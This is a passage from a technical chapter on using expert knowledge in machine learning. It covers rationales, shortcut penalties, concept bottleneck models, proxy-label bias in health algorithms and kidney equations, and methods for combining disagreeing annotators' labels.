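In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko asked annotators to highlight “rationales”, the phrases in a film review that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it. One of the researchers marked 1,800 reviews, highlighting an average of eight or nine phrases in each.

Their classifier gives every word a weight and adds the weights up, so that a positive total means a favourable review. For each marked phrase, the researchers made a copy of the review without it. For a favourable review, training then asks for

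score(review) − score(copy) ≥ μ

so the words in the phrase must together contribute at least μ. Suppose μ is 0.5 and the phrase "the romance was enchanting" contributes only 0.2. Training will tend to raise the weights of its words, and the loss includes a penalty for any shortfall that remains. This is a soft constraint, like the penalties in earlier sections, but it comes from one reader's comments on one review.

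With 1,600 training reviews, rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. But they could not replace the rest of the text, since a classifier trained only on the marked phrases did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases deleted.

### Penalizing the wrong reasons

It is sometimes easier to say what should not matter. In the method of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, an expert marks the irrelevant parts of an input, and training penalizes the model's sensitivity to them:

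loss = −Σₙ log p(yₙ) + λ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log pₙₖ)²

Here pₙₖ is the probability the model gives to answer k for example n, and p(yₙ) is the probability it gives to the correct answer. A_nd is 1 if the expert marked input d as irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's log probabilities would shift if that input changed slightly. The full loss also has a standard penalty on large weights. Ross and colleagues didn't reward sensitivity to the relevant parts, because nobody knows in advance how large it should be.

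Suppose a hospital scans its sickest patients on a portable machine that prints a mark in the corner of the image. Let s be 1 if the lung has a shadow and m be 1 if the image has the mark. In the training data, every patient with the disease has both and every other patient has neither. Two models of the log odds of disease fit equally well:

- Model A: −2 + 2s + 2m
- Model B: −2 + 4s

Both models give the sick patients an 88% probability of disease and the others 12%, so both have an ordinary loss of 0.13 per patient. With two possible answers, the derivative in the penalty is b(1 − 2p), where b is the weight on the mark and p is the probability of disease. For a sick patient, Model A's derivative is 2 × (1 − 1.76), or −1.52, and its square is 2.3. Model B's derivative is zero because it puts no weight on the mark. If λ is 0.1, Model A's loss rises to 0.36 and Model B's stays at 0.13, so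 training favours Model B. At a second hospital, whose scanner prints no mark, Model A would give a patient with a lung shadow only a 50% probability of disease, while Model B would still give 88%.

Ross and colleagues ran a similar test on handwritten digits. They added a small grey square to a corner of each image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that scored 96% on ordinary digits scored 55% with the squares added. When they penalized sensitivity to the square, accuracy returned to about its level on ordinary digits.

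They could not choose λ by testing on held-out training images because those images contained the same shortcut. Gennatas and colleagues had the same difficulty with clinicians' ratings. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about equal.

An expert can help even without knowing which shortcut to look for. Ross and colleagues also trained a series of models, each penalized for depending on the inputs that the earlier ones had relied on most. The expert can then compare several accurate models and pick the one with the most sensible reasons. On the digits with grey squares, the second model in the series already did not depend on the square.

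### How a shortcut can survive the penalty

The penalty applies to the slope of the model's output at the training examples, so a model can use the mark without being penalized. Suppose the mark adds 2(3m² − 2m³) to the log odds, where Model A had 2m. This is still 0 without the mark and 2 with it, so the model makes the same predictions as Model A and depends on the mark just as much. But the slope of the new term, 12m(1 − m), is zero at both values of m, so the penalty is zero.

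Forcing the model to be smooth would rule out such curves, but *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) argues that these methods need such strong smoothing that they perform below their potential. The paper instead proposes changing the irrelevant inputs during training and requiring the prediction to stay stable. Erasing the scanner mark, for example, would reveal that the curved model relies on it. This approach did better than earlier methods on artificial and real benchmarks, and combining it with an earlier penalty did better still.

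Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained models on medical images with masks that experts had drawn around the relevant regions. The masks improved accuracy when the test data differed from the training data. The researchers also examined attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a prediction. How far a model's map moved towards the experts' regions was not strongly linked to how well the model generalized. The researchers suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not always be in a specific part of the image. For example, a model could identify the hospital from the scanner's overall contrast, which affects every part of the image, including the lungs. A map that highlights the lungs is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut.

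Recent results are better when the researchers know what the shortcut is. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports experiments with spurious features planted in the training data. In these experiments, the models that also learned from reasons were the most accurate on clean test data for every dataset and sample size. For text in general, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) found in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* that rationales could improve accuracy on a new kind of text, but the benefit varied with the task and the model.

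### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model builds the experts' reasons into the architecture. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, graded the severity of knee arthritis from 0 to 3. The first stage, g, turns an X-ray into ten scores for concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second stage, f, calculates the grade from those ten scores and never receives the image. The two stages can learn together by minimizing

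loss = Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)]

where L_Y compares the predicted grade with the true grade y, and L_C compares each concept score with the expert's label cⱼ. Only training needs the concept labels.

A radiologist can correct a score and see how the grade changes. For example, if f added one point to the grade per unit of bone spur, a radiologist who saw that a "spur" with a score of 0.9 was a flaw in the image could set the score to 0, which would lower the grade by 0.9. This correction affects only one patient, whereas a doctor who edits a curve in the previous section's additive models changes it for all patients.

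On the X-rays, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error from just over 0.4 to about 0.3. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

Koh and colleagues took the corrections from the dataset's labels, so the results don't show how well radiologists would do in a clinic. The arthritis task also suits the method unusually well, because radiologists assign the grade by looking at these same concepts.

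Named concepts can also protect against shortcuts. The researchers pasted images of each bird species onto one type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network had an error rate of 63%, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Many species have black wings, so black wings appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the background was a poor guide to wing colour.

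### Information that leaks through the concepts

The second stage may learn to use information in the concept scores beyond whether each concept is present. Suppose the first stage gives bone spurs a score of 0.95 in severe cases and 0.85 in mild ones. Both scores mean "spur present", but the second stage can use the difference to predict severity. When a radiologist confirms the spur by setting the score to 1, that information is lost.

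*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) says that a concept leaks information about the label, Y, if the model's version of the concept, Ĉ, reveals more about the label than the true concept, C, does. This is written I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Leakage can make the concepts meaningless. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters, and separately with words from an article on Roman law. Their bottleneck models still classified over 85% of images correctly in a task with 100 classes. In these models, each concept score was a weighted sum of image features, and the classifier took a weighted sum of the scores. Together, the two steps are one weighted sum of the features, so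 the names of the concepts make no difference.

This works if there are enough concepts to preserve the information in the features. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that random concepts are very likely to keep the classes separable once their number is proportional to the number of features. It proposes a tree of small bottlenecks, each handling one part of the decision. If the tree has m bottlenecks, it would take m times as many random concepts to keep the classes separable.

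Tapli and colleagues instead added a non-linear step before the concept scores. Using irrelevant concepts then lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, which shows that the concepts now mattered. But accuracy was still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so some information was leaking.

A stricter remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before the second stage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised limit on what can pass to that stage. It also states that the opposite approach, representing each concept with a long list of numbers, tends to increase leakage.

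### When the list of concepts is incomplete

A model without leakage can be no better than its list of concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with computer-generated robots, whose body parts determined which of two types they belonged to. The researchers had written the rule that assigned the types, so they knew exactly which concepts mattered.

With the right concepts, a bottleneck model was correct 84.5% of the time, and 92.0% after perfect corrections. A standard network scored 88%. The researchers then used a list of concepts that annotators might have drawn up from the training robots, which had only six of the ten kinds of foot. After perfect corrections, this model was correct for 92% of the robots with familiar feet but only 77% of those with new ones. The list had no concept for whether a new kind of foot was pointed or flat, so corrections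 could not add that information. Three designs that pass extra information from the image to the second stage also failed to beat the standard network.

Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that useful models need some leakage, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, a model designed to prevent leakage identified 47.6% of birds, while one with an extra channel of 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.3%. The extra channel would normally make correcting concept scores useless, since the second stage can make predictions without using the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a second training loss, which measures the prediction error when every concept score is replaced with its true value. With this loss, corrections improved the predictions. For each species, the model's five most influential inputs also included, on average, 4.3 of the five that the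 leak-free model relied on, compared with 2.0 without the added loss.

This solution assumes that someone corrects every concept, but a busy clinician might correct only two. Suppose a model overstates joint narrowing and understates bone spurs, and the two errors cancel. Correcting only one makes the grade worse. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a partial correction can also produce a combination of concepts and extra information that never occurred in training.

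Verghese and colleagues trained bird models on 80 different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss did slightly better with all concepts corrected than with none. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss at some stage was higher than with no corrections. Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for any single correction that raises the loss. This reduced the share of orders with such an increase to 51.4% and the average worst increase by 93%, while accuracy stayed around 78%.

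An expert's mistake about the second stage can also make corrections less useful. In the robot task, knees counted against one type, but the first stage could not detect them. Skirzyński and colleagues imposed a plausible but wrong rule that knees must never count against that type, which in practice made the model ignore them. Accuracy before any corrections rose, because the model no longer used a knee score that was no better than a guess. Someone who tested the model only without corrections would therefore have kept the rule. But correcting every concept added only one or two points with the rule, compared with about eight without it.

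### Concepts supplied by language models

Labelling concepts is expensive, so many projects now use a language model to write the list and an image model to score each concept. Tapli and colleagues used concepts written by GPT-3 with a strong image network and reached 96.1% on the 100-class task, compared with 96.6% for a classifier that used the same network's features directly. They caution that their training method may still let information leak.

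The robot experiment shows why accuracy alone is a poor test of such concepts. The table gives the basic bottleneck model's accuracy before and after someone corrects every concept it predicted with low confidence. The image model in the third row is CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase.

| Source of the concepts | No corrections, % | Perfect corrections, % | Corrections by a language model, % |
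|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5 | 92.0 | 83.6 |
| List based on the training robots | 77.6 | 85.7 | 80.3 |
| Same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| Written by a language model | 72.7 | 64.1 | 41.1 |

With automated concepts, even perfect corrections lowered accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues tested why by "correcting" each model with its own answers, rounded to yes or no. Rounding changed none of the answers, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the models must have relied on information in the unrounded scores. The researchers saw the same drop on two real datasets.

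Language models were also poor substitutes for experts in correcting a model's concepts. On the first two lists, a language model and a simulated expert each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. But the simulated expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model's only 11%. Most of the language model's errors were about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers about knees, the gains swapped too, which suggests that a corrector's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the concepts that the model being corrected often gets wrong.

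### What reasons cost and when they pay

In Zaidan and colleagues' study, three of the four annotators took roughly twice as long to label a review and mark its rationales as to label it alone. The fourth took four and a half times as long. If marking doubles the time, 800 reviews with rationales take as long to annotate as 1,600 without. Training on the 800 with rationales gave an accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 88.5% for the 1,600 without, a difference of fewer than two reviews in a test set of 200.

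Marking rationales in only half the reviews was more efficient. With 800 reviews, 400 of them with rationales, accuracy was 89.2%, and the annotation took about as much work as 1,200 plain labels. Rationales are also useful when there are no more reviews to label. Marking half of the 1,600 raised accuracy from 88.5% to 91.7%. People may not have to do the marking, since *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) found that rationales produced by a program helped just as much as human ones.

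Concept labels can cost far more, because every example needs one for each concept. On the knee X-rays, a bottleneck model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the data. If labelling one concept takes a fraction r of the time needed to assign the grade, the ten concepts save labelling time when

0.25 × (1 + 10r) < 1

which means that r must be below 0.3. Radiologists might manage this, since they examine the same features to decide on the grade. The case is stronger if each new X-ray is itself expensive or exposes a patient to risk. On the bird photographs, the bottleneck models had at most a slight advantage, and only when data were scarce.

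Koh and colleagues also analysed a simplified linear version of the problem. With k concepts, d inputs and a large dataset, the avoidable error of a bottleneck model, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the labels and in the concepts. With ten concepts and 1,000 inputs, this ratio is 0.10 if the concepts have a tenth of the label's noise variance, but 0.51 if they are equally noisy. Paying for concept labels therefore makes most sense when experts can judge the concepts more reliably than the final answer.

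Skirzyński and colleagues found that using concepts helped greatly in checking completed Sudoku boards, where 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block is valid. The models had to be 99% accurate on the boards they decided and could leave the rest to a person. The basic bottleneck model decided 80% of the boards without help, while a standard network decided 3%. In this task, the list of concepts was complete and a fixed rule determined the answer from them. The researchers expect a similar benefit in checking forms, where a valid document must also meet many separate conditions.

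Marking a known shortcut can take much less work. For example, a scanner mark that always appears in the same corner needs only one outline. In a test with small coloured images that two different rules could classify, Ross and colleagues switched a network from one rule to the other by marking 50 images, or 0.2% of the dataset. When they marked everything except the pixels for the easier rule as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without any marks. When they marked only the pixels for the easier rule as irrelevant, the network had to use the harder rule, and its accuracy was lower than with no marks until the dataset was large enough for it to learn that rule.

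## When the accepted measure is the wrong target

A network could match the radiologists' knee grades from the previous section perfectly and still predict knee pain poorly. If a hospital cares about pain, the grade is only a proxy label, a measurable quantity used in place of the one people want.

Label bias is a systematic gap between the proxy and the quantity it stands in for. Random labelling errors, which the next section covers, partly cancel out over many examples, but a model learns a systematic gap as if it were part of the correct answer. Test labels with the same gap won't reveal the problem.

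### Predicting costs instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find candidates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm with access to its inputs, label and scores. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital.

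The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. Race was not an input. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered enrolling others above the 55th.

The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

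The algorithm could predict costs accurately but misjudge illness because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may struggle to travel to appointments or take time off work, and some Black patients distrust the health system or receive worse treatment from it. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialist care, but higher costs for emergency care and dialysis.

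Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection without this disparity. They compared a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if they had more chronic illnesses. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps used illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was meant to predict, so these figures measure the size of the disparity, and a real algorithm would probably not close all of it.

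To see what a different label could achieve, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the patients. For each model, the table describes the 3% of the remaining patients with the highest scores. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Training label | Share of all costs, % | Share of avoidable costs, % | Share of active chronic conditions, % | Black patients, % |
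|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5 | 18.7 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 18.2 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

Each model did best on its own label, so a developer who tested only on that label would have had no reason to change the label. The models differed by less than five percentage points on any of the three outcomes, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

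Doctors' judgement corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking those with the worst predicted health within these groups would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with a combination of health and cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same, and this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

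There were reasons to predict costs. The programme was partly meant to save money, and actuaries comparing ten leading algorithms had also judged them by how well they predicted costs. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that bias from mismeasured proxies is harder to detect than other kinds.

The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so this label could still understate the needs of people with poor access to care. The ideal label would be how much each patient would benefit from the programme. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and none of these models tests that assumption.

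### Learning from patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Researchers developed it decades ago by studying White British patients. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than White patients whose X-rays have the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the scale may not capture some of what makes knees hurt.

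The computer scientist Emma Pierson and her coauthors tested the second explanation in 2021 by training a network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. The scores ran from 0 to 100 and came from a questionnaire about pain during activities such as straightening the knee. The data consisted of 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 people who had arthritis or a high risk of it. They trained the network on 2,877 of these people and tested it on the other 1,295.

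The team did not discard the radiologists' knowledge. The loss for each knee was

(Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σⱼ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²

where Y is the reported pain, the Cⱼ are the Kellgren–Lawrence grade and 18 other features that radiologists had scored, and the hats mark the network's predictions. The radiologists' scores helped the network learn what to look for in a knee, but the main target was pain.

Among the test patients, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. The network's prediction also accounted for more of the gap between patients with lower and higher incomes (32%, compared with 16% for the grade) and between patients with and without a college degree (30%, compared with 8%).

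The change of label only partly explains why the network accounted for more of the racial gap than the grade did. The network accounted for 2.3 times as much when the team removed all Black patients from the training data, and an average of 4.9 times as much with equally large training sets that included Black patients.

Patients' reports of pain may also be biased. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, point out that the study treats these reports as the true standard and assumes, without a causal explanation, that the extra pain originates in the knee. If stress makes one group report more pain, a network trained on those reports could learn to predict more pain for that group.

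The network's only input was X-rays, so it could learn this only from something visible in them that goes with stress, such as signs of a patient's weight or race. To check for this, Pierson's team adjusted for race, income and education, and the network's coefficient for predicting pain fell only from 0.94 to 0.83. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial, income and education group. When the team trained it on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, it accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade. These results make it unlikely that the network was mainly recognizing who the patients were, but they don't establish that the features it used, which are still unknown, cause pain.

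The comparison also favours the network, because it was trained to predict pain, while the grade was designed to describe joint damage. Neither predicts an individual's pain well. The network explained 16% of the variation in pain scores and the grade 10%.

The choice of measure matters because patients with higher grades are more likely to receive knee replacements. In a simulation where surgery required both severe pain and a severe X-ray score, replacing the grade with the network's prediction doubled the share of Black patients' knees that were eligible, from 11% to 22%. Determining whether surgery would help these patients would require data on how similar patients fared after operations.

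### The race coefficient in kidney equations

Experts can also build a disputed convention into a model's inputs. Doctors assess kidneys by their filtration rate, the volume of blood plasma the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring this directly is laborious, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. The widely used 2009 CKD-EPI equation combined creatinine with age, sex and race. According to *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies*, the equation's developers used data from 8,254 people whose filtration rates had been measured directly.

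For a Black patient, the equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159. The justification was that Black participants had higher measured rates, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. Researchers often attributed this to greater muscle mass, which the equation did not include. The coefficient therefore applied the average difference to every Black patient, regardless of muscle mass.

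Suppose a patient's estimate would be 18 without the coefficient. If the laboratory records the patient as Black, it becomes 20.9. US patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant at a rate of 20 or below, so this patient could not start until their kidneys got worse. Jain, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, warn that the adjustment could restrict Black people's access to care, including transplants.

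In 2020, two US kidney organizations set up a task force to reconsider the coefficient. After ten months, it recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a 2021 version of the equation, refitted without race (*Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*).

Refitting the equation without race does not remove the average difference in the data. The refitted equation gives the same estimate to any two people with the same creatinine, age and sex. If measured filtration rates still differ by race among such people, for whatever reason, the estimate will tend to fall between the two averages, too low for Black patients and too high for others. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes two studies of this effect. One found that the refitted equation placed patients in the right stage of kidney disease about as often as before,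 with modest bias remaining. The other found larger bias and lower accuracy without race, even after accounting for other influences on creatinine.

A lower estimate of kidney function can help or harm a patient, depending on the decision. US transplant centres had to recalculate Black candidates' waiting times without the race coefficient. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of 274 eligible candidates at one centre gained waiting time, 2.7 years on average, while another 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. But some cancer drugs are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients from early-stage trials and ten cancer drugs. Dropping race from the 2009 equation raised the number of patients who would be ineligible or need an adjusted dose. The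 increase ranged from 61% to 163%, depending on the drug.

The effects can also be small. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* studied 21,617 people in Amsterdam and found that the 2021 equation modestly raised the measured rate of kidney disease among people of African ancestry and barely changed estimates of cardiovascular risk.

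A better measurement could settle much of this dispute. Cystatin C is another substance in the blood that reflects kidney function, and race was not associated with the accuracy of equations based on it. Both studies that disagreed about creatinine suggested using cystatin C.

### How an informative input can make decisions worse

Researchers can check kidney equations against directly measured filtration rates to see whether an input such as race makes the estimates more accurate. That check can be misleading when the label is a biased proxy. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that an input can improve predictions of the proxy while making predictions of the true outcome worse.

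Imagine a group of patients who each cost a hospital $6,000 last year. Half live nearby and use $3,000 of care per illness, so they have two illnesses each. The other half live far away and use $2,000 per illness, so they have three. Over the next year, everyone develops one more illness. The nearby patients then have three illnesses and cost $9,000 each, while the distant patients have four and cost $8,000.

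A model given only last year's costs predicts $8,500 for everyone. If a care programme has room for half of the patients, the hospital has to choose at random, and the patients it picks have 3.5 illnesses on average. A model that is also given where patients live predicts every cost exactly. The hospital then fills the programme with nearby patients, who have three illnesses each, and leaves out everyone with four.

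In general, let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the original inputs and Z the extra input. Ŷ is the best prediction of the proxy from X and Z together. Adding Z changes the expected squared error on the true outcome by

E[Var(Y′|X)] − E[Var(Y′|X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ, Y|X)]

The first two terms give the improvement in predicting the proxy, which is never negative. The covariance measures whether the new predictions rise and fall with the true outcome among people with the same X. Adding Z therefore reduces the error on the true outcome only if the covariance is more than half the improvement on the proxy.

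Applying this to the example requires costs and illnesses to be on the same scale. At an average of $2,500 per illness, the predicted costs correspond to 3.6 illnesses for nearby patients and 3.2 for distant ones. The improvement on the proxy is 0.04 and the covariance is −0.1, so the error on illness rises by 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24, from 0.26 to 0.50.

A simpler rule applies when the prediction is linear in a single extra input, Z. If, among people with the same X, Z goes up with the proxy but down with the true outcome, or the reverse, the model is better without Z. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, adding inputs generally helps.

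Zanger-Tishler and colleagues apply the rule to models that help judges estimate whether an arrested person will commit another crime. The label is usually a new arrest. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on crime itself, that person has probably committed fewer offences, since each offence was more likely to lead to an arrest. The same policing makes a new arrest more likely, so a model that uses neighbourhood as an input will rate that person as more dangerous.

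Whether to include neighbourhood depends on how likely people arrested in heavily policed areas are to reoffend, compared with others of the same age with the same record. Arrest records don't contain this information, so the researchers took 25,918 real felony cases and simulated future crimes under different assumptions about it. Leaving neighbourhood out gave better predictions of crime if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend, and including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to. Someone who knows how the police work in that county has to judge which assumption is closer to the truth.

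They also tested the idea on a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data. One model learned to predict costs from all 150 available inputs. The other learned to predict them from only the 128 that described current health, which left out past costs and demographic details such as race. Whatever the size of the programme, the second model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the following year and selected more Black patients.

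Caruana advises keeping a suspect input, such as asthma, during training and editing its curve afterwards. This advice is for models that people can read and edit, so it need not conflict with this result. In a model that nobody can edit, leaving the input out is the practical option, even if related inputs pick up some of its effect.

### Comparing labels before training

The most direct way to check a proxy is to collect the true outcome for some of the people in the dataset. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that a sample too small for training may still be large enough to compare sets of inputs. A hospital could also use such a sample to compare labels. For instance, doctors could examine a few hundred patients in person, and the hospital could then check whether costs or recorded diagnoses better match what the doctors found. The sample should include people who rarely use the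 hospital, since their records are most likely to understate their needs.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose AEquity, a check that doesn't need the true outcome. It tests whether a label picks out similar patients in different groups. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. For each candidate label, the researchers train autoencoders separately on the Black and the White patients whom the label marks as high-risk. They measure how the reconstruction error falls as the number of patients grows, and use this to estimate roughly how many examples the autoencoder needs for each group. A large difference between the estimates suggests that the label means different things in the two groups.

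They tried this on Obermeyer and colleagues' problem, with 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. With total costs as the label, the estimates for the two groups differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, which means about 1.4 times as many examples. With active chronic conditions as the label, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. This agrees with Obermeyer and colleagues, who had found active chronic conditions to be the less biased label. Among low-risk patients, however, the groups differed under all three labels.

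The researchers tested AEquity on a case where they already knew the answer. It measures whether the selected patients are alike, not whether they are the ones who need help. A label that missed the same illnesses in both groups could pass, and a good label could fail if the groups really have different illnesses.

Choosing the label with the smallest difference between groups can also mean predicting a different outcome from the one users need. In data from a US national health survey, Gulamali and colleagues found a smaller difference between Black and White people for death within five years (0.60) than for death within one year (1.00), and trained their model to predict the five-year outcome. A clinic deciding who needs urgent help would still need the one-year prediction.

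## Who labels the data, and what to do when experts disagree

After deciding what its labels should measure, a project has to choose who will assign them. Competent labellers often disagree about the same case, but most training methods expect one label per example. The project therefore needs a way to combine differing labels, or a reason to keep them separate.

### Voting and discussion

The simplest way to settle disagreements between experts is a majority vote among annotators who work separately. In adjudication, which takes longer, they then discuss the cases they disagree on until they reach a consensus. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods on photographs of the retina, where diabetes can damage the small blood vessels. Doctors grade this damage on a five-point scale. Three retina specialists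 graded about 1,800 photographs separately, then discussed every one they had disagreed on.

The specialists' consensus was that 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Working alone, each had caught between 74% and 82% of these. A majority vote would have caught 88%, and the other 25 cases were identified only in discussion. Three other ophthalmologists, who took no part in the discussion, caught about 75% each and 84% by majority vote.

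When the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus, the most common reason was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. The next most common was confusion between real damage and marks in the image, such as those left by dust on a lens. The discussions also revealed that some specialists had seen the same things in the photographs as their colleagues but had been using a wider definition of a related condition, macular oedema.

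Adjudication is expensive, so Krause and colleagues used it for only 0.22% of the images they used to develop a grading network. They trained the network on 1.6 million images with ordinary labels and kept the adjudicated ones for choosing settings such as image resolution. Such choices can depend on the quality of the labels used for testing. Sharper images raised the network's AUC for detecting any disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the adjudicated consensus, but the gain was under 1% when measured against the specialists' majority vote. A team with only the majority-vote labels might have decided that sharper images weren't worthwhile.

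The specialists discussed only the photographs on which they had disagreed. If all three had overlooked the same bulge, nobody would have looked again.

### Weighing votes by reliability

A majority vote counts a novice's opinion as much as a specialist's, so it can choose the less likely label. Suppose a specialist who is right 90% of the time says that a scan shows a disease, and two novices who are each right 60% of the time say that it doesn't. The majority vote is no. Suppose also that the disease was as likely as not beforehand, and that the three make their errors independently. By Bayes' rule, the specialist's "yes" multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each novice's "no" divides them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds are then 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so the probability of disease is 80%.

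The general rule is

log odds of yes = log prior odds + Σ log [P(vote | yes) / P(vote | no)]

where the sum runs over the annotators. Someone who guesses at random has no influence on the result, and someone who is usually wrong counts in reverse.

A hospital rarely knows how reliable its annotators are. It can test them on cases with known answers, or it can estimate their error rates from their labels alone, using the algorithm in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). The algorithm starts from provisional answers, such as the majority votes. It calculates each annotator's error rates as if those answers were correct, then uses the rates to reweight the votes and revise the answers. It repeats these two steps until the results barely change.

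A simple case shows how patterns of agreement can reveal reliability. If annotators 1 and 2 are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂, whatever the true answer, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their rate of agreement, c₁₂, therefore satisfies

2c₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

With three annotators there are three such equations, and solving them gives

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2c₁₂ − 1)(2c₁₃ − 1) / (2c₂₃ − 1)

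In the example, the specialist agrees with each novice 58% of the time, and the novices agree with each other 52% of the time. The right-hand side is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04, or 0.64, so a₁ is 0.9, as it should be. The calculation assumes that the annotators are mostly better than chance, because three people who were always wrong would agree just as often as three who were always right.

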